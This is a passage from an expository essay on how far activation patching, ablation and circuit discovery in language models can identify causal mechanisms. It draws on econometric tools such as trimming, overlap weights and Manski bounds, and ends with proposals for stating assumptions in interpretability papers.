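Even a patching score for one head contains an interaction with the rest of the network. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* measures this interaction by removing the head's clean output from a clean run, restoring it to a corrupted run, and comparing the two effects. In causal mediation analysis, the study of how effects pass through intermediate variables, removal gives the natural indirect effect and restoration gives the pure indirect effect. The difference between them is a four-point contrast in which the second component is everything that bypasses the head.

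Restoring the clean output of Name Mover 9.9 raised the logit difference by 2.575, but removing it lowered the logit difference by only 0.294. The interaction is therefore −2.281, almost as large in magnitude as the restoring effect. Among all 144 heads, 9.9 ranks first by restoring effect and twelfth by removal effect. The corrupted prompts here contained three different names, none repeated.

Ranking heads by restoring alone would create other errors. The nine Duplicate Token, Induction and Previous Token heads are all in the top 26 when heads are ranked by removing, but eight of them fall outside the top 26 when heads are ranked by restoring. A signal that a name has occurred twice has little effect when the rest of the network is processing a prompt with no repeated name.

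The two rankings agree much better when the original and corrupted prompts are similar. In GPT-2 small, their rank correlation was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt only swapped the two names, and 0.509 when it used three different names. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation with three different names was 0.15. But similar prompts can also make a ranking miss heads. With swapped names, ranking by removal would leave all four Induction heads outside the top 26.

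Groups of heads also interact. Replacing the outputs of the circuit's 26 heads with corrupted values lowered the logit difference by about 4.8, while replacing the outputs of all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The gap comes from the 118 heads outside the circuit. Ablating them lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was also ablated. Whether these heads help with the task therefore depends on whether the circuit is intact.

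The small contrasts between S-Inhibition heads and Name Movers don't contradict this. Kadu and colleagues changed two heads and fixed both heads' outputs. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* changes the whole prompt or a large group of heads, and later heads can respond. Premise 3 is more likely to hold for the narrower, two-head change.

### Different circuits that pass the same tests

If single measurements are consistent with several hypotheses, a search based on them may return several circuits. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted such circuits in a network small enough to search exhaustively. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, and they trained it to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They found 85 circuits that each reproduced the network's answers perfectly when the rest of the network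 was deleted. On average, each circuit had 535.8 valid interpretations as a set of logic gates.

They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for neurons that behaved like the algorithms' internal variables under patching. They found 159 perfect matches, with at least one for each algorithm.

The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training on several logic gates at once, up to about four, reduced the number, perhaps because the network then had less spare capacity.

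Chen and colleagues searched GPT-2 for alternative circuits, penalising the reuse of connections from an earlier circuit. On the IOI task they found two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 of roughly 32,500 possible connections. Each chose the correct name every time with all other connections set to zero. The two circuits shared 96 connections, or 4.1% of the connections in either circuit.

Removing the first circuit from the full model leaves 93% of the second in place, yet accuracy falls to 46.2%, about the level of guessing. The second circuit works alone, but the remaining 93% doesn't work alongside the connections that neither circuit uses. Either the 96 connections that the circuits share are essential, or the connections that neither uses interfere.

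Setting nearly every connection to zero can also make a component do something it never does in the intact model. The three-connection chain through head 10.7 scored 86.7% by itself, although 10.7 is a Negative Name Mover, which normally attends to the correct name and lowers its logit. Without the inputs that determine where it attends, the head probably spreads its attention evenly. It would then lower the logit of the repeated name more than that of the name that occurs once, favouring the correct answer.

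Some of the diversity comes from a loose search criterion. With another search method, the smallest overlap between two IOI circuits was 6.4% when the search rewarded only the correct answer, but 34% when it had to match the model's whole output distribution. The circuits may also share something essential. When Chen and colleagues banned the three-connection chain, their search no longer found a good circuit for the whole task. It succeeded only after they split the prompts by the order of the names.

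In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) interpret such differences less radically. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models on a task that requires copying a sequence, varying only how common the tokens were in the training data. Circuits for rare and common tokens looked different, but so did circuits from repeated searches under the same conditions. Connections found for one set of tokens usually helped with the others. In every model except the smallest, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance.

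The tests were also checked on small transformers that used one group of components to copy from the prompt and another to recall memorised answers. The tests detected separate circuits with different functions in these models, so their failure to detect specialisation in the Pythia models is informative. However, they couldn't detect differences between token positions or between features inside a component.

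The result also depends on the level of detail. Li and Subramani found that circuits made of heads and MLP blocks recur across examples of a task but overlap heavily between unrelated tasks, while circuits of single neurons are specific to a task but vary from example to example.

Méloux and colleagues point out that non-uniqueness need not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control a model's behaviour, since any circuit that does so reliably is good enough. It matters when researchers claim that a circuit is *the* mechanism, because another circuit with the same score may describe a different algorithm.

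The effects of changing neurons one at a time can still be a fair guide to the effects of changing them together. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested all 4,096 subsets of twelve selected neurons on two-step questions in three small language models. One question required going from *The Lion King* to Simba and then to Scar. Giving the neurons their values from the simpler question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" changed the answer from Scar to Simba. Across the models, the sum of the neurons' separate effects, scaled down by about a fifth, explained 84–90% of the variation between subsets. Only 22 of 2,112 pairs of neurons showed a clear interaction.

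The effects were additive, but the group of neurons that could change the answer wasn't unique. Among questions where patching all twelve neurons changed the answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it in 3 of 10 cases in Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 in Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 in Gemma-3-1B.

Additivity also does not show what the neurons contribute. In a separate test on capital cities, zeroing twelve neurons in Qwen3-0.6B cut the model's margin for the correct answer by 27%, and the neurons' individual effects summed almost exactly to this joint effect. Replacing their values with those from questions about other capitals changed almost nothing, because their activations were nearly the same on every question. The model depended on these neurons, but Yavuz found no evidence that they carried information about any particular city.

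## Restricting, bounding and stating the claim

When evidence doesn't identify an answer, a researcher can ask a narrower question, report a range, run a harder test, or keep the claim and state the assumptions behind it. Economists have long had tools for dealing with a lack of overlap, and interpretability researchers have begun to build their own. Each tool adds an assumption, changes the quantity being estimated, or does both.

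| Remedy | What it assumes | What it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Trimming (economics) | The people who remain are comparable | The average effect on people with a real chance of either treatment |
| Overlap weights (economics) | The same | The effect on a population weighted towards people who could have gone either way |
| Causal scrubbing (networks) | Unusual combinations of swapped values do no harm by themselves | Whether performance survives the swaps that a hypothesis permits |
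| Projection (networks) | A learned model describes natural activations well | The effect of moving the whole state to a nearby natural one |
| Worst-case bounds (economics) | The outcome has known limits | The original question, with a range |
| Adversarial ablation (networks) | An unused part can take any setting | Whether a search can find removals that change the output |

### Trimming and overlap weights

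Trimming means dropping people whose propensity scores are close to zero or one. Researchers used to choose the cut-offs case by case. In *Dealing with limited overlap in estimation of average treatment effects*, Crump, Hotz and colleagues (2009) worked out which group allows the most precise estimate. Their longer draft, *Moving the Goalposts* (2006), shows that keeping only people with scores between 0.1 and 0.9 is close to the best choice for many distributions.

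Suppose the training programme now admits a few workers without a driving licence. Of 100 licence holders, 50 attend, and of 100 other workers, two attend. Training raises weekly earnings by $80 for licence holders and $20 for the others. If earnings vary within each group with variance σ², the estimated effect for a group with N₁ attendees and N₀ non-attendees has variance

σ²(1/N₁ + 1/N₀),

which is 0.04σ² for licence holders and 0.51σ² for the others.

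| Method | Weight on licence holders | Weight on others | Effect it estimates | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full population | 50% | 50% | $50 | 0.138σ² |
| Trimming | 100% | 0% | $80 | 0.040σ² |
| Overlap weights | 93% | 7% | $76 | 0.037σ² |

Trimming more than triples the precision by discarding half the sample, but the resulting estimate applies only to licence holders. Overlap weights avoid a sharp cut-off by counting each kind of person in proportion to e(1 − e), where e is the propensity score. Each attendee gets a weight of 1 − e and each non-attendee a weight of e, so no one counts for more than one person. Under inverse propensity weighting, each of the two attendees without a licence would count for 50.

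The change of population can be drastic. In a well-known survey of job training, Crump and colleagues found that the most precise estimate required dropping 2,363 of 2,675 people. They argue that a precise answer about some group is sometimes enough, for example when a regulator wants to know whether a drug harms anyone. They don't claim that the remaining 312 people are of special interest.

Matsouaka and Zhou (2020), in *Causal inference in absence of positivity*, give a stronger reason for narrowing the question. Overlap weights favour patients for whom doctors are uncertain about the best treatment, the same patients a clinical trial would enrol. If a mother can't breastfeed for medical reasons, the effect of breastfeeding on her child has no practical meaning. They also object that trimming thresholds are often arbitrary, so researchers could choose the one that gives the result they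 want.

This defence applies to structural gaps. If a study of two drugs happens to include no Hispanic patients over 60 who took one of them, dropping that group leaves out people whom doctors will treat. Zhu, Mitra and Roy (2021), in *Addressing Positivity Violations in Causal Effect Estimation using Gaussian Process Priors*, keep everyone and let the uncertainty grow where overlap is missing. In their simplest case, with one treated and one untreated patient, the variance of the untreated patient's effect is

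η²[1 − η²/(σ² + η²) · exp(−(d/l)²)].

Here d is the distance between the patients' characteristics, σ² is the noise, η² is the variance assumed before seeing data, and l sets how quickly the effect can change. With η² = 1 and σ² = 0.25, the variance is 0.20 at distance zero, 0.71 at distance l and 0.99 at distance 2l. Far from the data, the estimate is just the prior assumption, so a researcher who assumed a small η² would report a narrow range with no evidence for it.

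### Restricting swaps with a hypothesis

Trimming by propensity score would discard every prompt in an ablation study, because overlap fails for all of them. A researcher can instead drop edits that produce states unusually far from natural ones, and report how many edits remain. Crump and colleagues choose their sample without looking at outcomes, so that they can't deliberately pick one that favours a result. For the same reason, an ablation study should fix its cut-off before anyone looks at the logits.

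*Causal Scrubbing* (Redwood Research, 2022) restricts edits to those that a hypothesis implies are harmless. A researcher first writes the hypothesis as a small diagram of calculations and states which part of the network performs each one. The method then replaces activations in every way the hypothesis allows.

Suppose a network receives three numbers. The hypothesis is that component A checks whether the first number is above 3, B checks whether the second is, D checks whether either is, and C doesn't matter. Take the inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4). Both first numbers are above 3, so A's activation on one input can replace its activation on the other. B's activations can't be swapped, because the second number is above 3 only in the first input. D's activations can be swapped, because each input meets at least one of the two conditions. C's activation can come from any input. The method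 works backwards from the output and makes all such swaps in the same run.

The score compares the average loss (the model's error) after scrubbing with two reference points:

recovered = (L_shuffled − L_scrubbed) / (L_shuffled − L_model),

where L_shuffled is the loss when the correct answers are randomly reassigned. For a small transformer that checks whether parentheses balance, two versions of a hypothesis recovered 88% and 84%. Combining their details reduced the figure to 72%, because a more specific hypothesis permits more swaps and so takes more risks. On text where a two-layer model could repeat earlier sequences, a simple account of how it does so recovered only 35%. After the researchers allowed information to flow through more pathways, it recovered 86%.

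Scrubbing doesn't guarantee that the network stays on its natural support. Every swapped value comes from a real run, but one scrubbed run of the parenthesis model could mix values from 51 inputs. *Causal scrubbing* proves in an appendix that the variables in the hypothesis still reach each step in natural combinations, but the activations that carry them may not if the hypothesis leaves something out. The appendix also concedes that swapped inputs should keep some of their usual correlations, and that the researchers don't know which ones matter.

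Allowing only harmless swaps also limits what the method can detect. Redwood Research notes that the method can't separate two features that always occur together in the data, or test a swap if no other input has the required property. It can also miss components that work against the behaviour, such as the Negative Name Movers, because scrambling them may help the model. When a reader suggested testing edits that should change the output, one of the method's developers replied that such edits might take the model so far off distribution that a correct hypothesis would fail.

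### Moving edited states back

Another option is to correct an activation after editing it. Grant and colleagues' extra loss term does something similar while an edit is being learned. In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic samples, on a billion activations from a language model's residual stream. To correct an edited activation, they rescale it, mix it half and half with noise, and use the diffusion model to remove the noise in 20 steps. The result should keep the general meaning of the edit but look like a natural activation.

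They tested this on steering, which adds a direction to the activations to push the output towards a concept. Strong steering often makes text repetitive or garbled. With the correction, Llama 8B's output expressed the concept more strongly at the same level of fluency. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) reports that moving activations along the curved surface that natural ones occupy gives more natural outputs than moving them in a straight line.

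Neither result concerns ablation, where the correction could undo the edit being tested. If a researcher deletes a Name Mover's output while other heads still write "Mary", the nearest natural state may be one with "Mary" at full strength. Luo and colleagues also model one token and one layer at a time, so a corrected activation can still be an unusual match for the activations at other tokens and layers. The correction also changes unedited activations, and applying it to clean runs of Llama 8B raised the model's loss by 0.051. An ablation study would therefore need to correct its clean runs too.

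Even a perfect correction would not isolate b's role in the invented network with b = 2a. Ablating b moves the state from (1, 2) to (1, 0). The nearest natural state is (0.2, 0.4), where all four formulas give 0.6 instead of the original 3. The correction removes the misleading effect of the fourth formula's extra term, but the drop of 2.4 now comes from lowering both a and b. Measuring the effect of b alone still requires a state outside the support.

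### Worst-case bounds

Around 1990, the economist Charles Manski showed how much researchers can learn without guessing the missing outcomes. They substitute the best and worst possible values and report the resulting range. In the original example of six workers, the data identify an effect of $80 for the four licence holders, but not what Eva and Finn would earn after training. If weekly earnings must lie between zero and $1,000, the average effect on all six lies between −$93 and $240. Adding the assumption that training never lowers anyone's pay raises the lower limit to $53. Readers can see how each assumption changes the range and reject any they don't believe.

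The same arithmetic works for an ablation if the outcome has limits. A logit difference has none, but a probability can't change by more than 1 in either direction. Suppose the estimand is how much a component normally adds to the probability of the correct answer. For 70% of prompts, the edited state stays on the natural support and the mean effect is 0.4. For the other 30%, the researcher assumes nothing, so the component's contribution could lie anywhere from −1 to 1. The overall contribution is then between

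0.7 × 0.4 − 0.3 × 1 = −0.02 and 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.58.

The data don't quite establish that the component helps. For that, just over 71% of prompts would have to stay on the support.

Clean runs can narrow the range. If the average probability of the correct answer on the remaining prompts is 0.8, the component can't be raising that probability by more than 0.8 or lowering it by more than 0.2. The overall range shrinks to between 0.22 and 0.52, so the overall effect is positive. The calculation still assumes that later layers process on-support edits normally, and it depends on how the researcher defines the support. If hardly any edited states fall within the support, the range covers nearly every possible effect.

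Such bounds seem rare, if they exist at all, in published work on ablation. The closest counterpart, *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, bounds only the error from testing a finite sample. It defines each score as an average over stated distributions of prompts and edits. Its intervals remain valid even if researchers check results as they come in and stop when they like.

One test on the indirect object identification (IOI) task scored each circuit by the share of the clean logit difference recovered when the circuit's clean activations were pasted into a corrupted run. A three-head circuit scored 0.964 and a 13-head circuit scored 0.972. About 100 runs were enough to establish, with 95% confidence, that each score was above 0.90. Precise scores therefore can't determine which of the two is the model's circuit, and the paper's stated scope is estimation, not identification.

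Researchers also can't settle which edits to use by doing more runs. For one simplified version of an image classifier, agreement with the original fell from 99.0% to 68.9% when the chance of swapping each hidden unit rose from 10% to 50%. The method also cuts off scores above 1, partly because extreme values may come from off-distribution edits. This makes the statistics easier but hides a useful warning sign, such as the scores well over 100% that Miller and colleagues found for some IOI circuits.

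### Surviving every combination of removals

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* makes the test harder instead of narrowing the claim. The output must stay intact under any combination of removals among the weight components the paper calls unimportant for a given text. Random combinations rarely include the worst one, so the method also uses an adversarial search, which starts from some setting of these components and repeatedly adjusts their strengths in the direction that most increases the damage to the output.

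The paper defends this strict requirement with an example of a false explanation that a weaker test would accept. The explanation is a lookup table with one invented component for each training text, which reproduces the model's output on that text and is labeled important only there. It passes perfectly when all the unimportant components are removed at once, because the right component remains. Restoring some of the other components would spoil the output and show that the explanation is false.

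The requirement also identifies components that cancel each other out. If one component adds 5 to a logit and another subtracts 5, removing both leaves the logit unchanged, but removing only one changes it, so both count as important.

The researchers applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. On average, about 205 of roughly 10,000 active components were classed as important at each token. Random partial removals among the rest raised the model's loss modestly, from 2.71 to 2.84. The adversarial search did far more damage as it ran longer.

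| Steps of adversarial search | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

If the figures are in nats per token, measured from the original predictions, the long searches in the last two rows must have found removals that make the model confidently wrong, which is spoofing in Li and Janson's sense. Lost information can't explain scores this high, because a model that had lost everything and gave equal probability to all 50,277 tokens would score at most ln(50,277) ≈ 10.8.

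The paper gives reasons both for and against counting this as a flaw in the explanation. Its researchers want more robustness than they achieved, but they describe a theoretical case in which requiring full robustness would rule out a good explanation, because the search can add up tiny amounts of interference from circuits that normally do almost nothing. They suggest requiring robustness only to removals that someone might realistically perform.

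Economists had a similar argument about which national characteristics correlate with economic growth. In 1992, Ross Levine and David Renelt called a relationship robust only if it survived every combination of control variables they tried, and very few did. Xavier Sala-i-Martin objected that one odd regression among thousands could disqualify a variable. In 1997, he used a less strict test based on the whole distribution of results and found that 22 of 59 variables passed.

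An unedited network runs with all its components at full strength, so every removal, even a mild one, creates a state that never normally occurs. Pointing this out about a particular combination of removals therefore doesn't settle whether it is a fair test. That depends on the claim being tested. If a paper claims that none of the removed components is used on some text, their settings shouldn't matter, and one damaging combination refutes the claim. If the claim is that a few components give a good short description of normal behaviour, a damaging combination that takes 160 steps of search to find is weak evidence against it.

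Some combinations of components deserve more weight than others. If a researcher explains two texts using one set of components for each, then merges the explanations, the merged set has to work for both texts. That combination is worth testing even though no natural run produces it.

### Stating the assumptions

Some assumptions remain under all of these remedies, and papers often leave them unstated. Lin and Liu, whose May 2026 position paper set out the three assumptions behind activation patching, audited ten interpretability papers. None had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed some of them. Five used a measure such as faithfulness to support a causal claim without saying what would make it valid support, and three did so in part. The other two papers were about how such measures fail.

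Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately and only one person coded them, so the figures can't be used to estimate how common the practice is. Two people then coded another 30 papers, using little more than titles and abstracts. They again recorded no dedicated section, but an abstract would hardly reveal one, so the audit of full texts is the better evidence, even though it covers only ten papers. On how far each of the 30 papers disclosed its assumptions, the coders agreed in 57% of cases, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.26 (0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Lin and Liu take this as a sign that papers state their assumptions unclearly, but it could equally mean that the coding rules were unclear.

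They propose that a paper should:

1. say in its abstract whether it makes a causal claim
2. name the strategy that is supposed to identify the answer
3. list the assumptions in a numbered section, with the evidence for each
4. test each core assumption, show how the results change without it, or say what finding would count against it
5. explain what remains of the conclusion if the main assumptions fail.

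For Wang and colleagues' IOI study, the numbered list would contain the three assumptions behind activation patching. The fourth step could use existing experiments, such as size-matched nulls to test for disturbance effects, the clamping test for hidden pathways and the four-point contrast for interactions.

Lin and Liu expect the objection that authors will paste in standard wording, and reply that reviewers should look for assumptions that could turn out to be false. The example of economics is somewhat encouraging, because economists kept disagreeing about identification but readers could see what they disagreed about.

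### Matching the claim to the evidence

Joshi and colleagues (February 2026) suggest checking the wording of a claim against Judea Pearl's causal ladder, which separates three kinds of question: whether two things occur together, what happens when someone changes one of them, and what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Evidence that answers one kind of question doesn't by itself answer the next.

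| Method | What the evidence supports | What researchers often want to conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | These features reconstruct the activations with few active at once | These are the model's own concepts |
| Written descriptions of features | The description predicts when the feature is active | The feature represents that concept |
| Circuit discovery | Ablating the circuit changes behaviour on the tested prompts | The circuit is a key mediator of the behaviour |

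Joshi and colleagues consider the causal ladder's claims about what would have happened in a particular case largely unverifiable. That is true of people, but a researcher can rerun a network on the same prompt with one change. Such claims are still hard to verify when the change is to a concept, such as making the prompt seem more harmful, because nobody knows exactly which activations to change. Rerunning the prompt also measures only the effect of the edit, which may differ from the role the edited component plays when the network runs normally.

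A pragmatic reply is that none of this matters if a method works. Joshi and colleagues cite evidence that concepts extracted from a chess program improved grandmasters' play, and that steering can make models refuse requests. A developer of causal scrubbing later reached a similar view, because the method kept showing that explanations were incomplete and the developer was no longer sure what a score of 50% meant. The developer now recommends judging techniques that use a model's internals by their performance on practical tasks.

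*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* includes such a test. The researchers edited one component by hand so that the model would complete emoticons with the letter "o", and compared this edit with ordinary fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on 947 examples made the same change with fewer side effects than the hand edit. Fine-tuning on only ten examples had fewer side effects than the hand edit near the emoticons but more elsewhere. The comparison is useful even though it doesn't settle whether the component is one of the model's true mechanisms.

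Usefulness is a good standard when the claim is that an edit is useful. The estimand is then the edit's effect in the setting where people will use it, and a test in that setting identifies it. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on one set of prompts doesn't show when the method will stop working. A method based on a wrong account of the mechanism can pass every practical test and then fail when the prompts change.

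### Rewriting a claim

A typical sentence in an ablation study might read: "Ablation shows that head 9.9 copies the correct name to the output and contributes 0.29 to GPT-2's logit difference." The number comes from an experiment in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*. Saying that the head "copies" the name requires other evidence, such as what the head attends to and what it writes. "Contributes" presents the effect of an edit as the head's normal role. The sentence also omits the replacement value and the behaviour of later components.

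*Circuit Condensation* shows how short the missing information can be. It states that every removed connection takes its value from a corrupted prompt, and that its count of connections doesn't mean the circuit would work with all other activity set to zero. With the same care, the sentence about head 9.9 becomes:

> On the tested IOI prompts, replacing the output of GPT-2 small's head 9.9 with its output on similar prompts containing three different names lowered the average logit difference by 0.294, with later components free to change. Pasting the head's original output into runs on the three-name prompts raised the average logit difference by 2.575. Treating either edit's effect as the head's contribution in unedited runs requires further assumptions about how the rest of the network responds, which these measurements do not test.
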